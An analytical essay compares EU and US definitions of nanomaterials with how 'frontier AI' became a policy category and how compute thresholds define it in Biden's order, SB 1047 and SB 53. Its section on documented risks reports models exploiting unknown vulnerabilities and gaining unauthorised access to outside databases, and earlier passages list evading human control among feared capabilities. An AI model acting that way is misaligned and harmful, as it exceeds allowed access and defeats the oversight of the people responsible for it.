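British ministers had left the legal status of nanoparticles to the European Union, whose officials needed a definition that a company could apply to a powder and an inspector could check. The resulting definitions determine whether a manufacturer must register a product, label it or pay for extra safety tests, so they resemble the definitions in AI law more closely than the NNI's definition does.

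### The 2011 definition

The European Parliament called for a science-based definition of nanomaterials in April 2009, and the European Commission provided one in its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial*. The recommendation defines a nanomaterial as a material containing particles of which at least half, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. A nanotube many micrometres long therefore qualifies if its diameter is within that range. Particles in clumps count individually, because they can keep their properties inside the clump or break free later. Materials of any origin can qualify, including welding fumes and manufactured powders.

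The European Commission, the EU's executive, left out both novelty and control, the two ideas that narrow the NNI's definition. Its *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) explains that the Commission wanted a yes-or-no answer to whether a material qualifies, so it avoided concepts such as a "novel property", which might be hard to enforce or might change over time. A particle's size doesn't change as chemists become familiar with its properties, so leaving out novelty removed one way the definition could drift. It also made the definition broad enough to include powders that companies had sold for decades.

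The definition does not depend on hazard either, so a harmless powder can be a nanomaterial. Officials wanted to identify materials that might behave differently from the same chemical in larger pieces, so that regulators would look at them more closely.

The European Commission acknowledged that these numbers had weak scientific support. Its scientific committee had advised that the upper limit of 100 nanometres was a common convention with no evidence behind it. The committee had also suggested that a material could qualify if as few as 0.15 per cent of its particles, rather than half, were under 100 nanometres. That is roughly the share of a bell curve more than three standard deviations below the average. A powder averaging 250 nanometres, with a standard deviation of 50, would have been on the borderline.

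The Commission rejected 0.15 per cent because too many ordinary materials would have qualified. It chose 50 per cent, reasoning that a material should be named for what most of its particles are. Legislators could use a lower threshold, down to 1 per cent, where concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it. The Recommendation was not binding, so its definition gained legal force only where legislators wrote it into another law.

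### Counting particles or weighing them

Suppose a powder has 60 particles of 50 nanometres and 40 of 500 nanometres, all of them spheres of the same material. By number, 60 per cent of the particles are nanoscale, so the powder is a nanomaterial under the European definition. Mass gives a very different result, because a sphere's mass grows with the cube of its diameter. The nanoscale share of the mass is

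m = (60 × 50³) / (60 × 50³ + 40 × 500³) ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15 per cent. (The match with the scientific committee's figure is a coincidence, since the committee was counting particles.) By surface area, which grows with the square of the diameter, the share is about 1.5 per cent.

The European Commission concluded that the best measure of dose for assessing safety depends on the material and the kind of harm. It preferred counting particles because weighing a powder that contains a few large grains can miss an enormous number of small ones. One grain a millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres.

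The legal result depends on whether nanoscale particles are measured by weight or by number. An American reporting rule of 2017 exempts materials in which nanoscale particles make up less than 1 per cent of the weight, so this powder would be exempt. To reach 1 per cent with the same 40 large particles, it would need about 404 small ones, or 91 per cent of the total by number. Chemical industry associations had proposed a threshold of 10 per cent by weight, which would require more than 4,400 small particles. European trade unions preferred a threshold of 80 per cent by number, with a separate category for materials between 10 and 80 per cent. They would have treated this powder as a mixture of a nanomaterial and an ordinary material.

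Counting particles also has a weakness. A manufacturer could take the powder outside the European definition by adding 21 large particles, which would lower the nanoscale share to 60 out of 121, just under half. All the small particles would still be there, and their number per gram would fall by only about a third.

### What the 2022 revision changed

The European Commission had promised to review the definition by December 2014 but did not replace it until June 2022. The replacement, *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), kept the range of 1 to 100 nanometres and the 50 per cent rule. Most of the changes settled disputes about what the old wording meant.

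The European definition now requires a nanomaterial to "consist of" particles, where the 2011 text used "containing". Some companies had worried that a liquid with a little nanoscale powder in it would count as a nanomaterial. Inconsistent translations had made this worse, since the French, German, Spanish, Italian and Swedish versions used words for "contain" while the Dutch and Danish versions already used words for "consist of". The particles must also be solid, because droplets and bubbles change size too easily to measure reliably.

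The 2011 text classed fullerenes, graphene flakes and single-walled carbon nanotubes as nanomaterials even if they measured less than 1 nanometre. Under Commission guidance, a single molecule was not a particle. A fullerene is a single molecule, so on a strict reading fullerenes below 1 nanometre were nanomaterials because the text named them, while larger ones were not. The revision excluded single molecules and replaced the list with general descriptions of very thin rods and plates, whatever their chemistry. Replacing the list was the only change the Commission expected to bring in more materials, and respondents to its consultation identified eight.

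The 2011 text also allowed regulators to classify a material as a nanomaterial by its surface area, since a finer powder has more surface for the same volume. The material had to have more than 60 square metres per cubic centimetre, the figure for spheres 100 nanometres across. But pores inside a large grain also add surface, so the test could wrongly classify a coarse material as a nanomaterial. The revision uses surface area only to rule materials out, at less than 6 square metres per cubic centimetre, the figure for spheres one micrometre across. The example powder has about 12, so someone would still have to count its particles.

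Environmental groups and other non-governmental organisations objected most strongly to removing the option to set a threshold below 50 per cent. The European Commission replied that no EU law had ever used the option, although a French decree setting up a national register had kept it. With a variable threshold, the same material could also have been a nanomaterial in one industry and not in another. Legislators could still impose duties on powders with fewer small particles, as long as they did not call those powders nanomaterials.

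The Commission added the word "identifiable" to its definition, so that particles inside a clump count only if they can be identified, because laboratories cannot always distinguish the parts of a clump. As microscopes improve, laboratories will be able to identify more of these particles. A powder that falls outside the definition today could therefore fall inside it later, even if neither the powder nor the text of the definition changes.

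### Separate definitions in EU laws

The Commission wanted a single definition for all EU legislation. According to its review, legislators used the 2011 version in three main laws, on biocides (products that kill pests or microbes), medical devices and chemicals. A 2018 amendment added specific requirements for nanomaterials to the chemicals law, REACH, and companies had to comply from January 2020. Laws on cosmetics and food already had their own definitions and kept them.

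| EU law | Materials covered | Share of particles that must be nanoscale |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics (2009) | Intentionally manufactured materials that are insoluble or persist in the body, with an outer dimension or internal structure of 1 to 100 nanometres | None stated |
| Biocides (2012) | Natural or manufactured substances containing particles of 1 to 100 nanometres | 50 per cent by number |
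| Novel foods (2015) | Intentionally produced materials of about 100 nanometres or less, and larger structures that keep nanoscale properties | None stated |
| REACH (amended 2018) | Natural or manufactured substances containing particles of 1 to 100 nanometres | 50 per cent by number |

Because of these differences, a material can be a nanomaterial under one definition but not another. A powder of 50-nanometre salt crystals meets the general definition, but in a face cream it isn't a nanomaterial under cosmetics law because it dissolves. A manufactured silica grain a micrometre wide, full of pores 10 nanometres across, could be a nanomaterial under cosmetics law because of its internal structure, but it would not be one under REACH unless it was a clump of smaller particles.

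Some of the variation between definitions is reasonable. Cosmetics regulators care about particles that stay in the body, and a particle that dissolves no longer has a size. But a company selling one powder to several industries may have to classify it several times. The food definition is especially hard to apply. In the wording Nanowerk (2013) reproduced, it covers clumps larger than about 100 nanometres if they "retain properties that are characteristic to the nanoscale", which requires the kind of judgement the Commission had tried to avoid.

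Attempts to align these laws have mostly stalled. The food and cosmetics authorities began considering the 2011 definition soon after it appeared, then decided in 2014 to wait for the review, which took eight years. In 2022 the Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH containing the new definition by the end of that year, according to FASI's *Nanomaterials, EU Commission provides a new definition*. The proposal had still not appeared by the end of 2025. When the Commission tried to bring the novel foods definition into line in 2024, the European Parliament vetoed the change.

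The cosmetics law may take longest to revise. The Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade body, reported in October 2025 that the timetable ran to 2029, with a legislative proposal expected in late 2027. Its director of regulatory affairs, Blanca Suarez-Merino, warned that the 2022 definition would reclassify common ingredients. Carbon black, a pigment, might start to count as a nanomaterial, while some forms of titanium dioxide and silica might no longer count because their particles are fused together or coated.

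Meanwhile, legislators have changed what companies must do when a cosmetic contains a nanomaterial. Companies have had to notify the Commission six months before selling such a product, which gives officials time to ask for a safety opinion before it reaches shops. In July 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this separate notification as part of a package to cut paperwork. National governments restored it, but without the six months' notice, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Council's list of changes to the cosmetics law includes none to the definition of a nanomaterial.

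The European Parliament's *Chemicals* reports that negotiators kept that compromise in June 2026. The Parliament gave its final approval on 22 October, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026), and ministers followed in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The new rules let a company notify the Commission shortly before it starts selling, a weakening that a regulator watching only the definition would have missed.

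### The American approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose not to adopt a definition. Its 2014 guidance, quoted in the European Commission's review, gives companies two points to consider. The first is whether a product is engineered to have an outer dimension, or an internal or surface structure, of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The second is whether it is engineered to have properties or effects that depend on its dimensions, even if those dimensions are as large as 1,000 nanometres. If either applies, the company should consider whether the product raises new safety questions and talk to the agency early.

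The second point extends to ten times the European limit, for good reason. Drug developers often enclose medicines in capsules of 150 or 200 nanometres, and the size of the capsules affects where they travel in the body. A strict limit of 100 nanometres would exclude these capsules.

Flexible guidance suits an agency that reviews most risky products before they go on sale. A company has to prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe, so the agency can ask about particle size whether or not the drug meets a definition. The approach is weaker for cosmetics. Most need no approval, so the FDA may never challenge a manufacturer that answers the two questions in its own favor.

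The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated nanomaterials under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which requires companies to notify the agency before making a "new" chemical. In 2008 the EPA decided, contrary to the Royal Society's recommendation, that particle size alone does not make a substance new, because the act identifies substances by their molecular structure. Titanium dioxide ground to 30 nanometres was therefore still an existing chemical, while carbon nanotubes could count as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite or diamond.

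The EPA's position was a plausible reading of the statute, but it left the agency knowing little about nanoscale versions of existing chemicals. In 2017 the agency tried to learn more through a reporting rule for substances that are solid at 25°C, contain particles of 1 to 100 nanometres, and have been made "to exhibit one or more unique and novel properties". Companies had to report what they made, how much, how they used it and what they already knew about its safety, but they did not have to run new tests.

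Like the NNI's definition, the rule depends on novelty, but here the companies that would have to report decide what is novel. Zócalo Public Square's *Why We Need to Define “Nanomaterial”* criticised the EPA's plans for this, arguing that ambiguities such as whether increased electrical conductivity would count made the requirements impossible to enforce. The criticism is fair for powders whose makers don't advertise their new properties, but "impossible" is too strong, because a company that does advertise them can hardly deny them to the EPA.

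The article also considered the simpler option of regulating a list of named materials, such as carbon nanotubes and quantum dots. A company can easily tell whether it makes nanotubes, but the list would go out of date as chemists developed new materials.

### Maynard against Stamm

Andrew Maynard published "Don't define nanomaterials" in *Nature* in July 2011, three months before the European definition appeared. Hermann Stamm, of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, replied in a letter to the journal in August. Bergeson (2011) summarised the exchange in *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials*.

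Maynard had once strongly supported a regulatory definition. In April 2011 he explained why he had changed his mind in a Nanowerk essay, *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials*. Toxicologists had found that size affects risk, but had not found any particular change at 100 nanometres. Particles can begin to enter the body at tens of micrometres across, and they do harm in different ways at different sizes. In *Nature* he suggested that regulators use a list of nine or ten attributes, including size and surface area, and act when a material reached a set value for any of them.

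Stamm agreed that nanomaterials vary widely, but he thought a definition was "urgently needed". According to NANOTEC's *Risk Factors*, he argued that all nanomaterials have nanoscale structures, which modify their other properties. He wanted to identify a general class of materials for attention, "whether they are benign or hazardous", and thought size was the best basis for defining it. He accepted that the definition would need revising as evidence accumulated.

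Maynard judged a definition by how well it predicts harm, and Stamm by how well it helps officials choose what to examine. A definition can do badly by the first standard and well by the second. For example, a hospital might offer a scan to everyone over 50, although most of them are healthy and the risk of illness does not suddenly rise at that age.

Maynard also objected that politics was replacing science. He cited a Commission official who had said the definition would ultimately be a policy decision, and complained that the scientific committee had never questioned whether a definition was needed. The official was right, since the Commission later chose a threshold of 50 per cent over the committee's 0.15 per cent. This is less alarming than Maynard suggested, because if no number marks the point where danger starts, somebody has to choose one by weighing the cost of examining harmless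 materials against the risk of missing harmful ones.

### How the definitions have worked

Experience since 2011 supports Stamm on whether regulators need a definition and Maynard on how little it tells them about risk.

Most users of the European definition want to keep it. In the Commission's 2021 consultation, 78 per cent of the 137 respondents agreed that a common definition makes the law more efficient and consistent, and only 10 per cent thought each law should have its own trigger. However, just over half the respondents came from industry, and companies may like a common definition because it saves them money, so the result is better evidence that the definition is convenient than that it protects anyone.

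Measurement has been harder than Stamm's case implied. Counting particles usually requires an electron microscope and someone who can interpret the images. If the particles are irregular, the analyst also has to choose which width to measure, such as the smallest distance between two parallel lines that touch opposite sides of the outline. Cheaper instruments estimate sizes from how a whole sample scatters light or settles in a liquid, and most of them measure a clump as one particle. Analysts can convert those results into counts only if the particles are nearly uniform, and the European Commission observed that in such cases it is usually obvious anyway whether the material meets the definition. Two competent laboratories can reach opposite conclusions about a borderline powder.

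This counts against Maynard's proposal too. If regulators struggle to measure one attribute consistently, a list of nine or ten could produce many more disputes. Some of the other attributes would be easier to measure, though. Laboratories can measure the surface area of a dry powder from how much nitrogen sticks to it, and the 2022 revision uses surface area so that some companies don't need microscopy. The Commission also pointed out that companies generally need to classify a material when they prepare a regulatory file, not every time they make a batch.

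The little evidence on compliance is mostly discouraging. After the REACH requirements took effect in 2020, the European Chemicals Agency reported that companies had registered far fewer nanomaterials than it had expected. In 2018 French consumer-protection inspectors reported finding nanoparticles in many of the foods and cosmetics they had tested, mostly without the label that EU law requires. These French cases fell under the two laws with no stated threshold, where a company can most easily argue that its product doesn't count. A better definition still might not have helped much, because companies also ignore clear rules when inspections are rare.

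Titanium dioxide shows that a material can raise safety concerns without meeting the definition. Food manufacturers used it for years as the white colouring E171. Up to half of its particles by number were nanoscale, so it generally fell just short of the 50 per cent threshold. The European Food Safety Authority examined the small particles anyway and concluded in 2021 that it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned E171 in food in 2022. As Maynard would have predicted, the general definition did not reliably cover E171, but regulators were still able to act.

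European regulators have in practice combined the two men's ideas. Under REACH, particle size determines whether a substance is a nanomaterial. If it is, the company must describe the material's shape, surface area and surface treatment, which are similar to the attributes Maynard wanted regulators to consider. But a company whose powder is 49 per cent nanoscale may never have to supply these details.

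Nobody has tried Maynard's full scheme, but the closest test also concerned titanium dioxide. In 2020 the EU classified it as a suspected carcinogen when people inhale it as a powder in which at least 1 per cent of the particles are 10 micrometres or smaller. Officials based that size limit, which is a hundred times the nanoscale one, on how deeply particles travel into the lungs. Manufacturers sued, and in 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification because the scientific assessment had used the wrong density to calculate how much dust would overload the lungs. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. Companies can challenge a trigger tied to a specific hazard by disputing the science behind it, but under the 50 per cent rule they can dispute only the particle count.

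## How "frontier AI" became a policy category

The European definition of a nanomaterial covers powders that were already on sale, but companies and governments began defining "frontier AI" in 2023 mainly because of dangers they expected from future models.

The phrase is a little older, and at first it did not imply danger. Making Science Public's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023) traced it through news and academic databases and found uses from 2018 onwards, several in Chinese sources. In March 2018 China's science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts to work on "frontier AI-related science issues", by which he seems to have meant research at the leading edge.

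### A definition built on "could"

Twenty-four researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023 (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It defined frontier AI models as very capable foundation models which "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Developers train foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. Its examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

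They did not think any existing model had such capabilities. They wrote "could" because they wanted safety rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. New capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software. Models can also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

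The definition left out narrow systems, which do one kind of task, even when they were dangerous. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The definition excluded that system but might include a general chatbot that had never helped anyone make a weapon. Anderljung and colleagues reasonably argued that people who build a dangerous narrow tool can usually foresee the harm, so legislators can write specific laws for such tools.

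"Could" is also hard to apply. A regulator would have to judge how likely a model was to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules covered it, and nobody had a reliable way to do that. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. Some of them would have preferred to define frontier AI by capability alone, as work that aims at new and broad abilities. They also discussed using a training compute threshold as a proxy, as several laws later did.

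They expected the category to change over time. Better defences against misuse would take some models out of it, while better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models with less compute. They also warned of "regulatory creep", in which officials define dangerous capabilities more and more broadly.

### From danger to capability

By early November, four more definitions had appeared. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement of a new industry body by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, included one. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and gave a definition, which UKTN (2023) reported. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its upcoming AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, used a different one. The fourth is in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*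 (2023), a statement that 28 countries and the European Union agreed on at the summit and that the UK government published.

| Definition | Models covered | Danger in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, July 2023 | Very capable foundation models | Possible severe risks to public safety |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Large general models that exceed the best existing ones | None |
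| UK taskforce, September 2023 | Very capable foundation models | Possible severe threats to public safety and global security |
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the best existing ones | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same, plus some narrow AI | Possible harm, for narrow AI only |

The taskforce's definition matches, almost word for word, one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July summary of the white paper by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager. By the time of the summit, the danger was described in the text around the definition rather than in the definition itself. The British discussion paper defined frontier AI by capability and then described how people might misuse it or lose control of it. The Bletchley governments declared that its most significant capabilities could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The four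 companies listed safety research as their forum's first objective. Each document linked risks that were still mostly hypothetical to a class that included, or would soon include, the successors of ChatGPT and its rivals. The UK government acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated.

A definition by capability is easier to apply, because officials can compare models without first proving that any of them is dangerous. But it assumes that the most capable models are also the most dangerous, and small differences in wording matter. The forum defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", and required its members to deploy such models. Under a literal reading, no developer could qualify for long, because a model becomes an existing model as soon as its developer deploys it.

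The British wording, "match or exceed", solved that problem, but it referred to "today's most advanced models" without giving a date. If "today" means November 2023, every model as good as the chatbots of that time still counts, including many that are now unremarkable. If it means the day someone applies the definition, a model stops counting once its rivals overtake it, however dangerous it is. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment but cautioned against governing only those.

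### Severe risk as the reason for the term

American officials kept molecular manufacturing at a distance, even though the NNI's definition was broad enough to include it. By contrast, officials adopted the term "frontier AI" because of severe risk. A minister told the UK Parliament in September 2023 that the taskforce had been renamed to acknowledge its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". Within two months the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. No American agency ever had a comparable role in molecular manufacturing.

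The groups' different goals partly explain this. The NNI's supporters wanted research money, which public alarm could threaten, while Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules and argued for them mainly by pointing to the possibility of severe harm.

The technologies also differ, which limits the comparison. Nobody has built an assembler, and making better sunscreen does not bring one closer. Toxicologists also learn nothing about assemblers by testing sunscreen. Frontier models already exist, and the methods that make them better at ordinary work may also make them dangerous. According to the UK government, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4, released months later, scored around the human median. Regulators can test each new model for early signs of a dangerous ability.

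*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* similarly argues that the popular picture of tiny robots could fail without hurting the field, because products such as quantum-dot televisions and mRNA vaccines never depended on it, whereas ChatGPT is both AI's famous demonstration and its product. The essay is about whether the industry could survive disappointed expectations, but its point also applies to regulation. Officials could regulate nanoscale powders without dealing with assemblers, but they cannot so easily separate a model's useful abilities from its harmful ones, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

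Continuous progress can still be hard to predict. Anderljung and colleagues reported that overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more training compute, but that particular skills, such as unscrambling words, had sometimes improved suddenly. Critics thought these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

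### Objections to the term

Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation who took part in the summit, complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Making Science Public found uses from 2018 that count against this, but he was closer to the truth about the industry's influence on the definition. The white paper *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) has 24 authors. Eight of them, including three of the six main contributors, listed an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation, and OpenAI published the paper on its own site.

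In the white paper, however, Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation would not be enough, and they discussed requiring licences. Large companies might still gain from licences that smaller rivals could not afford, or from limits on competitors who give their models away. The paper lists concentration of power and regulatory capture among the dangers of its own proposal. When a company helps define a term, there is good reason to check who benefits, but here the duties would fall mainly on the companies that promoted the term.

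Others disliked the metaphor. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) pointed out that Americans had long used the idea of a frontier to excuse land grabs and exploitation. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term altogether. The term probably does flatter AI companies by presenting them as pioneers. Yet it has not been used only to justify expansion, since Anderljung and colleagues used it to argue for restrictions.

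Critics most often complained that speculative risks were drawing attention away from existing harms. Stilgoe called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, argued that looking for dangers that might never exist distracted people from biased systems already in use in policing and job interviews. Nordmann had made much the same complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology.

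The Centre for Future Generations replied that policymakers could focus on frontier AI at one summit without neglecting older systems. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Lazar (2025) defended thinking ahead, provided that writers are humble about their predictions and keep to a defined technological horizon. He also criticised much writing on existential risk for treating the outcome as inevitable.

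The governments at Bletchley did mention bias, privacy and fairness, but spending is better evidence of their priorities. Britain had set aside £100 million for its taskforce before renaming it, and the money was meant to help the country adopt safe AI. The new focus may therefore have displaced the promotion of AI more than any work on bias.

The last objection is that the term has no fixed meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms, found that people often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. The five definitions of 2023 partly support this objection. Vagueness does little harm in a summit declaration, which imposes no legal duties. It matters more in a statute, because courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may not be the one specialists had in mind. Legislators can avoid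 much of this problem by defining the term in the law.

### What Stix and Maas took from nanotechnology

Two years before the summit, Stix and Maas worried in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that such quarrels would weaken everyone who wanted good AI policy. They described a loose division between scholars concerned with present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with more advanced future systems. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for people supporting the same practical measure for different reasons, and gave the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

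Nanotechnology was one of their three historical cases. In a single paragraph, they suggested that the field had suffered from public division, culminating in the dispute between Drexler and Smalley, and had missed a chance to promote political engagement with responsible development. They contrasted it with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set standards for genetic engineering, and with the experts whose united opposition to missile defences helped produce the 1972 treaty.

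The nanotechnology case does not support this inference well. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether a machine was possible, not about whether near or distant risks deserved more attention. Governments did not lose interest in responsible development either, and American agencies kept funding it after the two men's letters appeared. Molecular manufacturing lost political attention, but Congress had turned away from it before the letters came out. Three chosen cases are also too few to support the inference, since Stix and Maas did not look for divided communities that succeeded or united ones that failed.

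The feasibility study in the House bill would have been a better example for them, because both believers and sceptics could have supported it without conceding anything.

Stix and Maas also saw that their remedy could fail if people agreed on principles too broad to guide any action. The Bletchley Declaration comes close to this. Both China and the United States endorsed it, but the governments that endorsed it promised little beyond cooperation and research.

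### From hypothetical to documented risks

In 2023 a sceptic could fairly say that nobody had seen a general-purpose model do the worst things on Anderljung and colleagues' list, but that has become harder to say about cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns". Models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues expected such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

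Stilgoe's phrase "mostly imaginary" therefore no longer fits cybersecurity, one of the two fields the Bletchley governments singled out. These incidents provide little evidence about the other, biotechnology. They also fall well short of a catastrophe and do not settle Sharkey's claim that AI poses no existential threat. Whether a risk is speculative now has to be judged separately for cyberattacks, biological weapons and human extinction.

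The incidents also make the choice between the two kinds of definition matter more. A model that can break into computers keeps that ability after newer models overtake it. A definition based on danger would still cover that model until defences improved, while one limited to the most capable models of the day would drop it. In 2023 this difference was largely theoretical, because nobody had yet identified a general-purpose model dangerous enough to test it.

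## The 10^26 compute threshold in American law

American lawmakers have mostly avoided arguing about the word "frontier" by defining it with a number. Three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's administration chose that number in October 2023, when no model on the market had used that much training compute, and legislators have copied it since.

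The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from August 2026, found no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold. Nanotechnology's 100-nanometre limit has no strong technical basis either, though it has been useful. But toxicologists could test particles on both sides of that limit, whereas in 2023 nobody could test a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold.

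### A placeholder in an executive order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes both definitions in full. The first resembled the one Anderljung and colleagues had proposed in July 2023. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Applying this definition would have required a good deal of judgement.

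The order therefore included a simpler test for which companies had to report to the government. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. This test was meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly.

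The Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had used 10^26 again to identify "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

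State legislators kept the higher of the order's two compute thresholds and dropped the lower one. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under the order, but it falls outside California's current law, which covers only models trained on broad data. Separate laws could cover such tools, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, but the frontier laws alone now cover less of the biological risk than the order did.

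### SB 1047: from capable models to expensive ones

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of "covered models" to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmark tests as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

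The second clause was meant to account for better algorithms. If a developer in 2027 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 using a hundredth of the compute, the new model would still be covered. But in May 2024 no developer had released a model above 10^26 operations, so there was nothing to compare other models with. The clause would also have covered more models every year, because it fixed a level of performance that would become ordinary. That is reasonable if a model with a given ability stays equally dangerous, but it would burden many small developers if defences improve or if the 2024 level was never very dangerous.

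Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version removed the capability clause and added a cost floor. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. *Legal Considerations* explains that both changes narrowed the definition, because the capability clause had been an alternative to the compute threshold and the cost floor was an additional condition.

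Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip could manage in 2024, and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so the bill would cover the model. If the rent fell below $1.44 an hour, the same training would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer apply. Even at $2 an hour, a developer might get below $100 million by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones for most of the arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed.

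The final version also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute thresholds. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, one version of the bill required the agency to update the definition every year.

With this power, the agency could easily have narrowed the definition but could hardly have widened it, because only the legislature could change the cost floors. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so even if the agency had lowered the main threshold to 10^24, the definition would still have excluded any model that took fewer than 7 × 10^25. That minimum would have risen as computing became cheaper.

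Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law about the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection was stronger against the final text than against the version the Senate had passed in May.

### SB 53 and the revenue test

A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It uses the same threshold and has no capability clause. It mainly requires developers to publish information about their safety practices, and most of it took effect in January 2026.

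SB 53 is more precise than the earlier texts about what counts as training compute. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), developers must add up the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.) If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model partway through the second stage.

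The law applies to "frontier developers". Under the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology, a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A small firm that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars is therefore not a frontier developer, even though the modified model took more than 10^26 operations to train in total. A company that starts training a frontier model is covered even if it never finishes.

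The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Earlier amendments set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A start-up with no sales and several billion dollars from investors could train the most capable model in the world and still have only the lighter duties. But SB 53 uses revenue more carefully than SB 1047 used cost. Under SB 53, a developer below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, whereas SB 1047 would not have covered a model below its cost floor.

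No agency can change the compute threshold in SB 53. The California Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which doesn't have to adopt them. This makes the definition more stable than the one in Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day in office, but also slower to correct.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

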